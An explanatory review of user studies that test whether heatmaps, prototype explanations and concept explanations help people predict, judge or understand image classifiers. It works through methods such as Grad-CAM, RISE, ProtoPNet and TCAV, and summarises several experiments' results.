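# Do heatmaps, prototypes and concept explanations help people understand image classifiers? The evidence from user studies

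## What kinds of visual explanation are tested on people, and what counts as helping?

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and outputs a class label, usually with a confidence score. Given a photograph of a small streaky brown bird, a bird species classifier might output "clay-colored sparrow" at 85 per cent confidence. The model computes the label using millions of numerical weights, and the label does not show which properties of the photograph produced it. This matters because a classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. For example, if most training photographs of wolves contain snow, the classifier may label a husky on snow as a wolf.

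Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many ways to explain an image classifier's output, and most belong to one of three families. Heatmaps mark the regions of the image that are said to have mattered. Prototype explanations match parts of the image to patches of training images that stand for a class. Concept explanations describe the output in terms of visual properties that many images share, such as stripes or a curved beak. User studies measure whether people do a task better after seeing these explanations. Many of the studies use CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Most participants cannot tell the species apart unaided, so they cannot rely on what they already know.

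### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a picture laid over or beside the image, often with red marking the regions that mattered most. The algorithm that computes it is called an attribution method. Grad-CAM is the most common one in user studies. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found it in 57 per cent of the 68 studies she reviewed.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which process an image through a sequence of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns tend to correspond to parts of objects and its maps still preserve the positions of those parts, which later layers lose.

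Write $y^c$ for the network's raw score for class $c$, and $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map. The gradient of $y^c$ with respect to a cell of $A^k$ is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $Z$ cells of the map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

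It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to a streaked crown and has a weight of 0.8 for "clay-colored sparrow", while another responds to foliage and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with a crown value of 2 and a foliage value of 0.5 gets 1.6 − 0.15 = 1.45 and shows up red. A cell with only foliage gets a negative value, which Grad-CAM sets to zero, so the cell stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture.

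The heatmap is coarse because, for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is stretched from a grid of 14 by 14 cells to the size of the photograph. On the sparrow, it would be a blur over the head, and a viewer could not tell whether the bill or the stripe above the eye mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this problem with a picture of a cat, where the heatmap located the animal but did not make clear why the label was "tiger cat" in particular. To address this, they multiplied the heatmap by a finer map of pixel gradients and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

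Perturbation methods need no access to gradients or feature maps. They change the image and record what happens to the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random portions of the image many times over and note the class score each time. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over all the random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

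Here $I \odot M$ is the image with the masked portions darkened, and $f$ is the model's score for the class. If the sparrow score stays high whenever the head is visible and drops whenever it is hidden, the head appears red in the heatmap. LIME, an older perturbation method, works on whole segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the recorded scores. These methods take more computation than Grad-CAM because they run the classifier once for each mask, while Grad-CAM needs a single forward pass and part of a backward one.

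*RISE* includes a photograph of two birds that the classifier scored 100 per cent for "bird" and 39 per cent for "person". The heatmap for "person" placed most of the evidence on the left-hand bird. A developer can learn something from that, but the heatmap doesn't show what about the bird resembled a person. Müller identifies this as the general limit of heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. A red patch on the sparrow's head could equally mean that the classifier responded to colour, streaking or the shape of the bill. Heatmaps for the same photograph can also differ between methods, because Grad-CAM measures sensitivity to small changes in the feature maps, while RISE measures the effect of hiding regions.

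### Prototypes and similar training images

Grad-CAM and RISE explain a classifier that already exists. Prototype methods usually build the explanation into the classifier's own computation. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained on the CUB birds. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one patch. The network also stores ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. For the $j$-th prototype, the network finds the patch of the new photograph that lies closest to it, at a distance $d_j$, and converts that distance into a similarity score $g_j$:

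$$g_j = \log\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite for a perfect match. A distant patch scores near zero, and the score rises steeply as the distance shrinks. In one worked example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of the head of a similar species, Brewer's sparrow. Under the formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

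The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w^{(k,j)}\, g_j$$

Training starts with a weight of 1 between a species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between the species and other species' prototypes. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the final score depends almost entirely on resemblances to the species. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head match scored 6.499 and the wing match scored 4.392. With weights of 1, together they would add 10.891 to the species score. The explanation shows people the matched pairs of patches and these numbers.

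During training, Chen and colleagues also replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. The displayed patch is therefore what the network compares against, unlike an illustration picked afterwards. The design reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same type.

The viewer still can't tell in what way two patches are alike. The distance is between lists of numbers inside the network, and two patches that are close by that measure may share a colour, a texture or something no person would pick out. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this ambiguity by showing several training patches for each prototype. If the patches share a shade of blue and little else, the shade is probably what matched.

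A simpler, related method is the nearest-neighbour explanation, which shows the whole training images that the model treats as most similar to the input. It does this without matching parts, and it works with an ordinary classifier. For the sparrow, it might show three other sparrow photographs with their species names.

### Concepts

Concept explanations do try to name the property. One way is to look for a concept inside a trained network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard tool for this, the concept activation vector. To find out whether streaks matter for the label "clay-colored sparrow", an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of streaked things and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups.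 The concept vector $\mathbf{v}_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the streaked group.

The next step is to measure how the class score changes when the activations of a photograph $\mathbf{x}$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla h_k\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)\cdot \mathbf{v}_C$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the activations at the chosen layer, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$. The method's main result, the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images for which this quantity is positive. A score of 0.9 for streaks would mean that moving the activations towards "streaked" raises the sparrow score in nine out of ten sparrow photographs. Unlike a heatmap, which covers one image, the TCAV score describes a whole class.

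Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A vector that passes this test may still not correspond exactly to the concept it is named after. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes concept vectors that are inconsistent from one layer to the next, entangled with other concepts, or dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

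The other way is to force the classifier to work through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predict the species from those attributes alone. The attribute scores serve as the explanation. A birder who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can also correct that entry, and the model then recomputes the species. The most accurate of their bottleneck versions misclassified 19.9 per cent of test photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network.

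An accurate concept score can still mislead people about what the model relies on. A score for "brown wing", for example, may not be based on the wing. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species carries the same attributes, whether or not they are visible. The audit found that these labels match what annotators marked in the individual photograph only about 82 per cent of the time. Classifiers given only the per-photograph annotations identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues concede that annotation noise may account for part of the gap. But when they restricted a model to small local patches to see where its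 concept scores came from, they found that it used the bird's head as a proxy for attributes of the body, wing and tail.

### The tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels that the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users as they do their real work, such as radiologists diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part at lower cost. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as how fast the class score falls as software deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered these proxies most appropriate once experiments on people had validated the kind of explanation being evaluated. Most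 user studies of heatmaps are human-grounded. In Müller's collection, at least 62 per cent of studies recruited laypeople, and 9 per cent recruited experts in the subject of the images.

Within these studies, four tasks do most of the work.

- **Predict the output.** The participant says which label the classifier will give, whether or not the label is correct. Performance on this task is called simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim list it as forward simulation, next to a harder variant, counterfactual simulation, in which the participant says what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
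- **Judge whether the output is right.** The participant sees "clay-colored sparrow" and accepts or rejects it.
- **Classify the image with help.** The participant names the bird, with the model's output available. This is decision support, and the measure is the accuracy of person and model together.
- **Find the features the model uses.** The participant reports what the classifier relies on, for example that it responds to snow and ignores the animal.

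What a task measures depends partly on how the explanation is shown. If participants can see it while they predict the model's output, it may give the answer away. For example, a row of patches from clay-colored sparrows suggests that the model chose that species. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by showing explanations only during a training phase. Participants then have to apply whatever rules they learned to new images, without explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which compared heatmaps and prototypes on birds, kept explanations visible but hid the species names.

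Success at one task does not carry over to another, because the tasks call for different knowledge. For example, a classifier might output "Brewer's sparrow" for almost any sparrow on a wire fence. A participant who notices this pattern has found the feature the classifier relies on and can predict its output for new photographs very well. But she is hardly better at judging whether the output is right for a particular bird on a fence, since she still cannot tell the species apart. An ornithologist could judge every output from the bird alone without ever noticing the fence.

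In decision support, the participant can see the model's label, so being able to predict it doesn't help. She adds value only by overriding wrong outputs while leaving right ones alone. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 photographs out of 100. Without an explanation, she accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and wrongly overrides the other 8. She corrects 6 of the 20 wrong outputs and accepts 14, so the joint score is 78. If an explanation then persuades her to accept everything, the score rises to 80. This looks like a small benefit, but she now accepts all 20 errors. Accepting wrong outputs like this is called over-reliance, and a single accuracy figure can hide it. Careful studies therefore report results for right and wrong outputs separately and compare the joint score with the model's score on its own.

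### The comparison

A score means little unless we know how participants would have done without the explanation. In a hypothetical study, people see 100 bird photographs, each with the classifier's label, and judge whether the label is right. The researchers chose the photographs so that half the labels are wrong. Different groups see different extra information.

| What participants see besides photograph and label (invented figures) | Correct judgements out of 100 |
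|---|---|
| Nothing, and they guess at random | 50 |
| Nothing | 63 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 64 |
| Control heatmap, unrelated to the classifier | 65 |
| One similar training photograph | 69 |
| The classifier's confidence score | 71 |

The heatmap group scores 14 points above chance but only one point above the group with no explanation. It would be true to report that people with heatmaps judge the classifier far better than chance, but that lead includes everything participants can do by looking at the bird and the label. Müller criticises two real studies on these grounds. Both found heatmaps useful for simple image classification, but they had compared them with random guessing or random image segments, which she regards as a weak test. Only 56 per cent of the studies in her review included a condition without an explanation.

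Colin and colleagues use the stricter comparison in their measure for the prediction task. They divide the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a value of 1 means no benefit. The invented figures give 64/63, or about 1.02. Dividing by chance accuracy instead would give 1.28.

Some earlier studies measured the no-explanation baseline by showing participants images first without explanations, then showing the same people the same images with them. Colin and colleagues object that people improve with practice, so scores would rise in the second round even if the explanations didn't help. They assign different people to each condition instead. The baseline also depends on how often the classifier is right. If the classifier in the invented study had been right on 90 photographs out of 100, a participant who pressed "right" every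 time would have scored 90 with no understanding at all.

Any coloured overlay might also change behaviour, perhaps because people look longer or attend more closely to the bird. A control explanation tests for this. Colin and colleagues used a map that marks whatever stands out visually in the image and is computed without the classifier. If a control like this helps people as much as the real heatmap does, the gain cannot come from information about the model.

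Comparing an explanation with a confidence score or a simpler explanation helps a developer decide whether it is worth including. If the confidence score, a single number the classifier already produces, supports better judgements than the heatmap does, as in the invented table, a developer has little reason to add the heatmap for that purpose. The comparison matters even more for elaborate explanations, since ten prototypes with source images and similarity scores take far longer to read than one similar photograph. For real applications, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more ambitious standard, based on how well explanations written by people help other people with the same task. This would show how much room for improvement is left, which none of the rows in the table can show.

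### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Many evaluations ask participants how much they trust the classifier, or which of two explanations they prefer, instead of giving them a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim include the choice between explanations in their list and describe it as a basic test of face validity. These answers are easy to collect, but they do not measure understanding. A participant who only thinks she understands the sparrow classifier can give the same rating as one who does, so researchers need a question with a correct answer to tell them apart.

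Higher trust also does not count as helping in itself. Trust is useful when the classifier is right and harmful when it is wrong, and a rating of general trust does not separate the two cases. Heatmaps seem likely to raise trust in both. A red patch on a bird's head looks sensible whichever species the classifier names, and in HIVE, Kim and colleagues report that participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Müller notes that across the literature, heatmaps often raised self-reported trust but did not improve how well people and classifier performed together.

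Questions about trust can still be useful if the researchers know the right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues showed untrained people explanations from two networks, one more accurate than the other, in cases where both made the same prediction, and asked them to compare the networks. Participants who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps could identify the more accurate one. Unlike a satisfaction score, this result is evidence that the maps helped, because a misleading explanation could have led participants to choose the less accurate network.

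## Do heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will say?

Experiments have compared how accurately people predict a classifier's output with and without heatmaps. Heatmaps raised accuracy by about six percentage points in one 2020 experiment and lowered it by about ten in another from the same year.

### Two early experiments

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether VGG16, a convolutional network, would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in seven others. The researchers deliberately did not maximize the network's accuracy, so that it would have weaknesses to discover.

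For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar images from the training set. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half the participants saw a heatmap next to every example, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to make a prediction about. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the output score among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Half of each group also saw the network's ten highest class scores for every example. Participants earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

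Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The class scores made no significant difference, and participants were about equally confident in all the groups.

Both figures look worse given the photographs the researchers chose. The network was right about only six of the 14. It missed the animal in four and falsely reported one in the other four. A participant who looked for the animal and assumed that the network would agree with her would have scored 43 per cent (6 out of 14). A participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 per cent (10 out of 14), better than either group. Participants did not know this mix and seem to have trusted the network too much, expecting it to be right in 67 per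 cent of cases. Across all groups, they predicted 79 per cent of the correct detections, 47 per cent of the false ones and 37 per cent of the misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people believed about the network. When participants listed the features they thought it was sensitive to, 84 per cent of those named in the heatmap groups were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 per cent in the other groups. For horses, people with heatmaps mentioned the legs, tail, belly and outline more often, while people without them more often mentioned colour and background. The researchers had no independent record of what the network relied on, so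 they could not check whether the new beliefs were more accurate. But even a correct belief may not help much with prediction. Someone who knows that legs matter still has to guess whether the network will detect a horse with two legs hidden behind a fence, because she doesn't know how far the score will fall or whether a clear view of the head will make up for it.

In the other experiment from 2020, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang showed photographs that a classifier had mislabelled to 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw each photograph with its correct label, knew that the classifier had got it wrong, and had to pick the classifier's label from five options. The other four options were chosen at random from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which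 the classifier was trained.

Workers in the heatmap condition saw five heatmaps of the photograph. One came from Grad-CAM and another from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of the class score over many noisy copies of the image. The other three came from a perturbation method that looks for the 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image that best preserves the classifier's output and blacks out the rest.

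In a first round, workers correctly guessed 81 per cent of the classifier's wrong labels without heatmaps and 73 per cent with them. This comparison is fairly loose, because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version, using the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and assigning each worker to only one condition. Accuracy was 73 per cent without heatmaps and 63 per cent with them.

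The loss came mainly from two types of classifier error. When the classifier had confused the object with a similar-looking one, workers' accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent with heatmaps. When it had apparently relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain", their accuracy fell from 59 to 41 per cent. Workers did slightly better with heatmaps when the classifier had labelled a different object in the picture or relied on one part of the object, but the gains were not statistically significant.

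The multiple-choice format may explain part of this pattern. Because the alternatives were random, a worker could often find the answer by picking the option that resembled the object or belonged in the scene. This strategy works well for lookalikes and needs no knowledge of the classifier, which is why people without heatmaps scored so far above the 20 per cent expected by chance. Five heatmaps that black out or recolour parts of the photograph could easily distract workers from this strategy. Shen and Huang acknowledge that the heatmaps may have interfered with one another because they all appeared on the same page. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this display did harm, but it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM alone would have done so.

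### Training with heatmaps, testing without them

Shen and Huang's workers saw each photograph's heatmaps only while guessing its label, so they had no chance to learn how the classifier behaved. Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people examples to learn from, but their sample was small and they tested only one attribution method. Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on learning, with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 723 passed the checks for attention and understanding. This left about 30 people per condition in each of three scenarios. Six of the eight conditions tested different attribution methods, and the other two were a no-explanation baseline and a control heatmap that carried no information about the classifier.

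Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they first saw five training images with the classifier's output and, except in the baseline condition, a heatmap. They then saw seven new images without heatmaps and predicted which of two classes the classifier would output. They could look back at that session's training images during the test, so that the result would depend less on memory.

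Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents them from giving away the answer. Suppose an attribution method marked the top left corner whenever the classifier's output was "wolf" and the bottom right corner whenever it was "husky". A participant who saw these heatmaps during the test would soon predict every output. But she would have learned nothing about which properties of a photograph lead to "wolf", so she would have to guess once the heatmaps were hidden.

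Hiding the heatmaps also matches practical use more closely. Computing a heatmap usually requires running the classifier, which also produces its output. Someone who needs to predict the output beforehand, for example to decide which photographs are safe to give the classifier, will not have a heatmap.

Colin and colleagues call their ratio of the two groups' accuracies the Utility score. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output on a test image $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}$ be a participant who has trained on $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ a participant who has trained on the same images without them. The score after $K$ images is

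$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

For Grad-CAM in the husky and wolf scenario, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions after training with Grad-CAM (%) | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Correct predictions after training without explanations (%) | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

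The overall Utility score summarises the ratios across the sessions. Colin and colleagues define it as the area under the curve that the ratios trace, and the plain average of the three reproduces their published value:

$$\frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} \approx 1.34$$

In other words, people who had trained with Grad-CAM made about a third more correct predictions than people who had trained without explanations.

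Because the Utility score is a ratio, its highest possible value depends on how well people do without help. In the leaf scenario, the baseline group averaged 75 per cent, so even participants who predicted every output correctly would have scored only about 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM's score on huskies. The scores are therefore suitable for comparing attribution methods within a scenario, but the gain in percentage points is safer for comparing scenarios.

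### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The table gives the Utility scores for all three scenarios. Results in bold were significantly better than the baseline. "Plain gradient", the simplest method, colours each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in it. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients as the image changes step by step from black to the full photograph. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

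| Heatmap seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky scenario follows an experiment from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The classifier, a convolutional network called InceptionV1, had learned from a biased set of photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Colin and colleagues chose the images so that the classifier was wrong about half the time, which meant that a participant who simply named the animal would have scored 50 per cent. The baseline group averaged 62 per cent over the three sessions, so some people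 probably worked out part of the rule from the outputs alone. The Grad-CAM group averaged 82 per cent. This improvement is the clearest benefit of heatmaps in any of the prediction experiments. It arose because a few heatmaps with red patches on the snow are enough to suggest the rule, and anybody can check a new photograph for snow.

On huskies, the control group averaged 59 per cent, three points below the baseline, so a coloured overlay alone does not explain the gain. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the gap is small, the groups had about 30 people each, and the control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves. It seems safer to say that the control heatmap did not help.

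In the leaf scenario, the classifier had to separate two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae, that people cannot tell apart by the outline of the leaf. Participants had to notice finer features, such as the veins or the edge. The baseline group averaged 75 per cent. The three methods that did significantly better, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, averaged between 83 and 85 per cent. This gain is harder to interpret than the one for huskies, because here the researchers did not control for people's own ability to classify the leaves. The heatmaps may have helped partly by teaching participants to tell the families apart, which would also have improved their predictions if the classifier was usually right on these images.

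The ranking of the methods also changed between the two scenarios. Grad-CAM was the best method on huskies but not significantly better than the baseline on leaves. The plain gradient was one of the two weakest methods on huskies and one of the two best on leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both. An attribution method chosen for its results on one classifier could easily be the wrong choice for the next.

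In the fox scenario, no method beat the baseline. The classifier was ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the two classes were kit fox and red fox, which it often confuses. Half the images were again ones it had misclassified. The baseline group averaged 60 per cent, as did the group shown plain gradients, the best of the six methods. The Grad-CAM group averaged 54 per cent, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant overall, so this is not good evidence that Grad-CAM did harm. Still, Grad-CAM had added 21 points on huskies and clearly produced no similar gain on foxes. Colin and colleagues suspected that the main problem was that heatmaps in general show where the evidence is but not what it is.

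Another possible reason is that the classifier's errors on foxes have many unrelated causes, in which case no explanation could have taught people to predict them from 15 examples. The baseline group's accuracy on foxes was 58.8 per cent after both five and 15 training images, whereas on huskies and leaves it rose by seven or eight points. On huskies, a single rule, snow behind wolves, accounts for most of the classifier's behaviour. With only one pair of classes, the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps failed or the classifier is hard to learn. Repeating the scenario with several pairs and much longer training would help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead used the same train-then-test procedure to evaluate CRAFT, a concept method.

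### Predicting what happens when the image changes

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single heatmap is often not enough for counterfactual simulation, where people predict how the output will respond to a change in the image. Suppose that a heatmap marks a goldfinch's head and wing in red as evidence for "goldfinch". People might expect the goldfinch score to fall if the head is covered. The score will fall sharply if the classifier needs both parts but will barely change if either one is enough, and the heatmap can look the same in both cases.

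To find out how often classifiers have several sufficient sets of evidence, they divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 square patches and searched for small regions that were enough on their own. Let $f_c(x)$ be the classifier's confidence in class $c$ for the whole image $x$, and $f_c(N)$ its confidence when only the region $N$ is visible. A minimal sufficient explanation is a region $N$ for which

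$$f_c(N) \geq 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

and which contains no smaller region that also meets this condition. For the VGG network, about 80 per cent of images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. The search found close to two such regions per image on average, even when they were not allowed to share a patch.

A structured attention graph is an alternative to a heatmap. Its top level shows up to three regions of the image that are each sufficient for the classification, along with the classifier's confidence for each. Below each region, the graph shows versions with one patch removed and the confidence for each version. The branches continue until the confidence drops below 40 per cent. For a photo of a goldfinch, a reader could see that the head or the wing alone gives high confidence, but that the head without the bill gives much less.

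Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two versions with different parts covered and chose the one that would get the higher confidence for the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Students with the graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right. Those with Grad-CAM got 5.3, and those with I-GOS, a method that searches for the pixels with the greatest effect on the score, got 5.4. Guessing would give 5. The students with graphs were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

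Some of the advantage comes from how the test worked. The graph stayed on the screen while students answered, and it listed the classifier's confidence for many partly covered versions of the same photograph. The two versions in the question were not among them, but students could click on either one to highlight the entries that overlapped with it. They were partly looking up the answer, which Colin and colleagues' procedure would have prevented. In a follow-up with 40 more students, removing either the clicking or the graph structure lowered the scores significantly. The graph without clicking still beat both kinds of heatmap, so it conveyed some information that they lacked. It is an open question whether students could have applied that information to a different goldfinch. This may not matter to a developer who wants to know how robust one particular output is, although students took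 longer to read a graph than a heatmap.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested heatmaps on two tasks from the daily work of machine learning engineers. All 43 participants had machine learning experience, and each did both tasks. The models were versions of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, that detected whether a photograph contained a bus or a train. In the model selection task, participants compared a properly trained model with one whose training images had been mislabelled so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead, then said which model was more likely to be right about a new photograph. In the counterfactual task, they said whether blurring a large rectangle in the photograph would change the model's output. Each task had 32 training examples and 12 test questions on individual images.

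Some participants saw heatmaps only in the training examples, and others also saw them while answering. The researchers added an "oracle" heatmap, which they generated with hand-written rules so that it pointed to the right answer. In the model selection task, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always showed which model was right. If people could not use these heatmaps, they would be unlikely to do better with real ones.

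| Heatmap | When shown | Which model is right? (% correct) | Will blurring change the output? (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | Training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle | Training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

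After correcting for the number of comparisons, Im and colleagues found no significant difference between any heatmap group and the group without heatmaps. This is weak evidence that heatmaps have no effect, because the seven groups had only about six people each and the margins of error were around ten percentage points. A true gain of 12 points, like the one for SmoothGrad in training, could easily go undetected. The 19-point loss when SmoothGrad stayed visible during the test narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance.

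Participants who trained with oracle heatmaps, which contained the answer, still got a quarter of the model selection questions wrong. Many never worked out what the highlighting meant. One decided that a model was detecting "long horizontal smears". A heatmap can evidently contain all the information a person needs and still not help if they don't know how to read it.

When participants described the models in their own words, five of the 12 with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with one of the six without heatmaps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but on these figures only the artificial oracle heatmaps did. In the blurring task, if the model had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring did not make it find one. Five of the six people without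 heatmaps noticed this, compared with only three of the 24 with real heatmaps. The difference is large, though the groups are tiny, and may have arisen because people with heatmaps were busy interpreting the colours.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, asked similar questions about an object detector, a related type of model that draws boxes around the objects in a scene. Their detector, YOLOv5s, looked for vehicles in photographs of roads. The 68 participants predicted which vehicles it would find and where it would report one that was not there. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output. Between two rounds of these tasks, all participants studied other images that showed what the detector had found, missed and falsely reported. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

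Both groups became better at predicting false reports and the effects of covering part of a vehicle, but the heatmap group improved no more than the other. Neither group became better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss. Qi and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help, partly because Yang and colleagues (2022) had found a benefit for image classifiers. After tracking participants' eye movements, Qi and colleagues concluded that people already looked at the parts of a vehicle on which the detector depended. If so, the heatmaps mostly showed people what they would have assumed anyway, unlike a heatmap that highlights the snow behind a husky.

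### Vision transformers and multimodal models

All of these experiments used convolutional networks, mostly VGG, Inception and ResNet, which date from 2014 to 2016. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between all the patches at each layer. Others are multimodal. CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a dog" and "a cat". A heatmap for such a model shows which regions contributed to the match with a given phrase.

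This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the heatmap to predict the label. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, point out that the heatmap for "cat" on a photograph of a dog often highlights the dog. The model represents each phrase as a list of numbers, a vector of length 1, and related phrases have vectors that point in similar directions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "cat". If the heatmap depends linearly on the text vector, which holds at least approximately for many attribution methods, then

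$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

$V_{\text{dog}}$ and $V_{\text{cat}}$ are the heatmaps for the two phrases on the same photograph, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of the "cat" vector that is orthogonal to the "dog" vector. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59. At that value, the cat heatmap includes the dog heatmap at more than half strength. A viewer would see red on the same animal for both phrases and would have little basis for telling which label the model scored higher.

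Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing the shared part of the text vector before computing the heatmap. This should make the heatmap more specific to its phrase, but we can't tell from that alone whether people who train with such heatmaps could predict the model's output for a new image.

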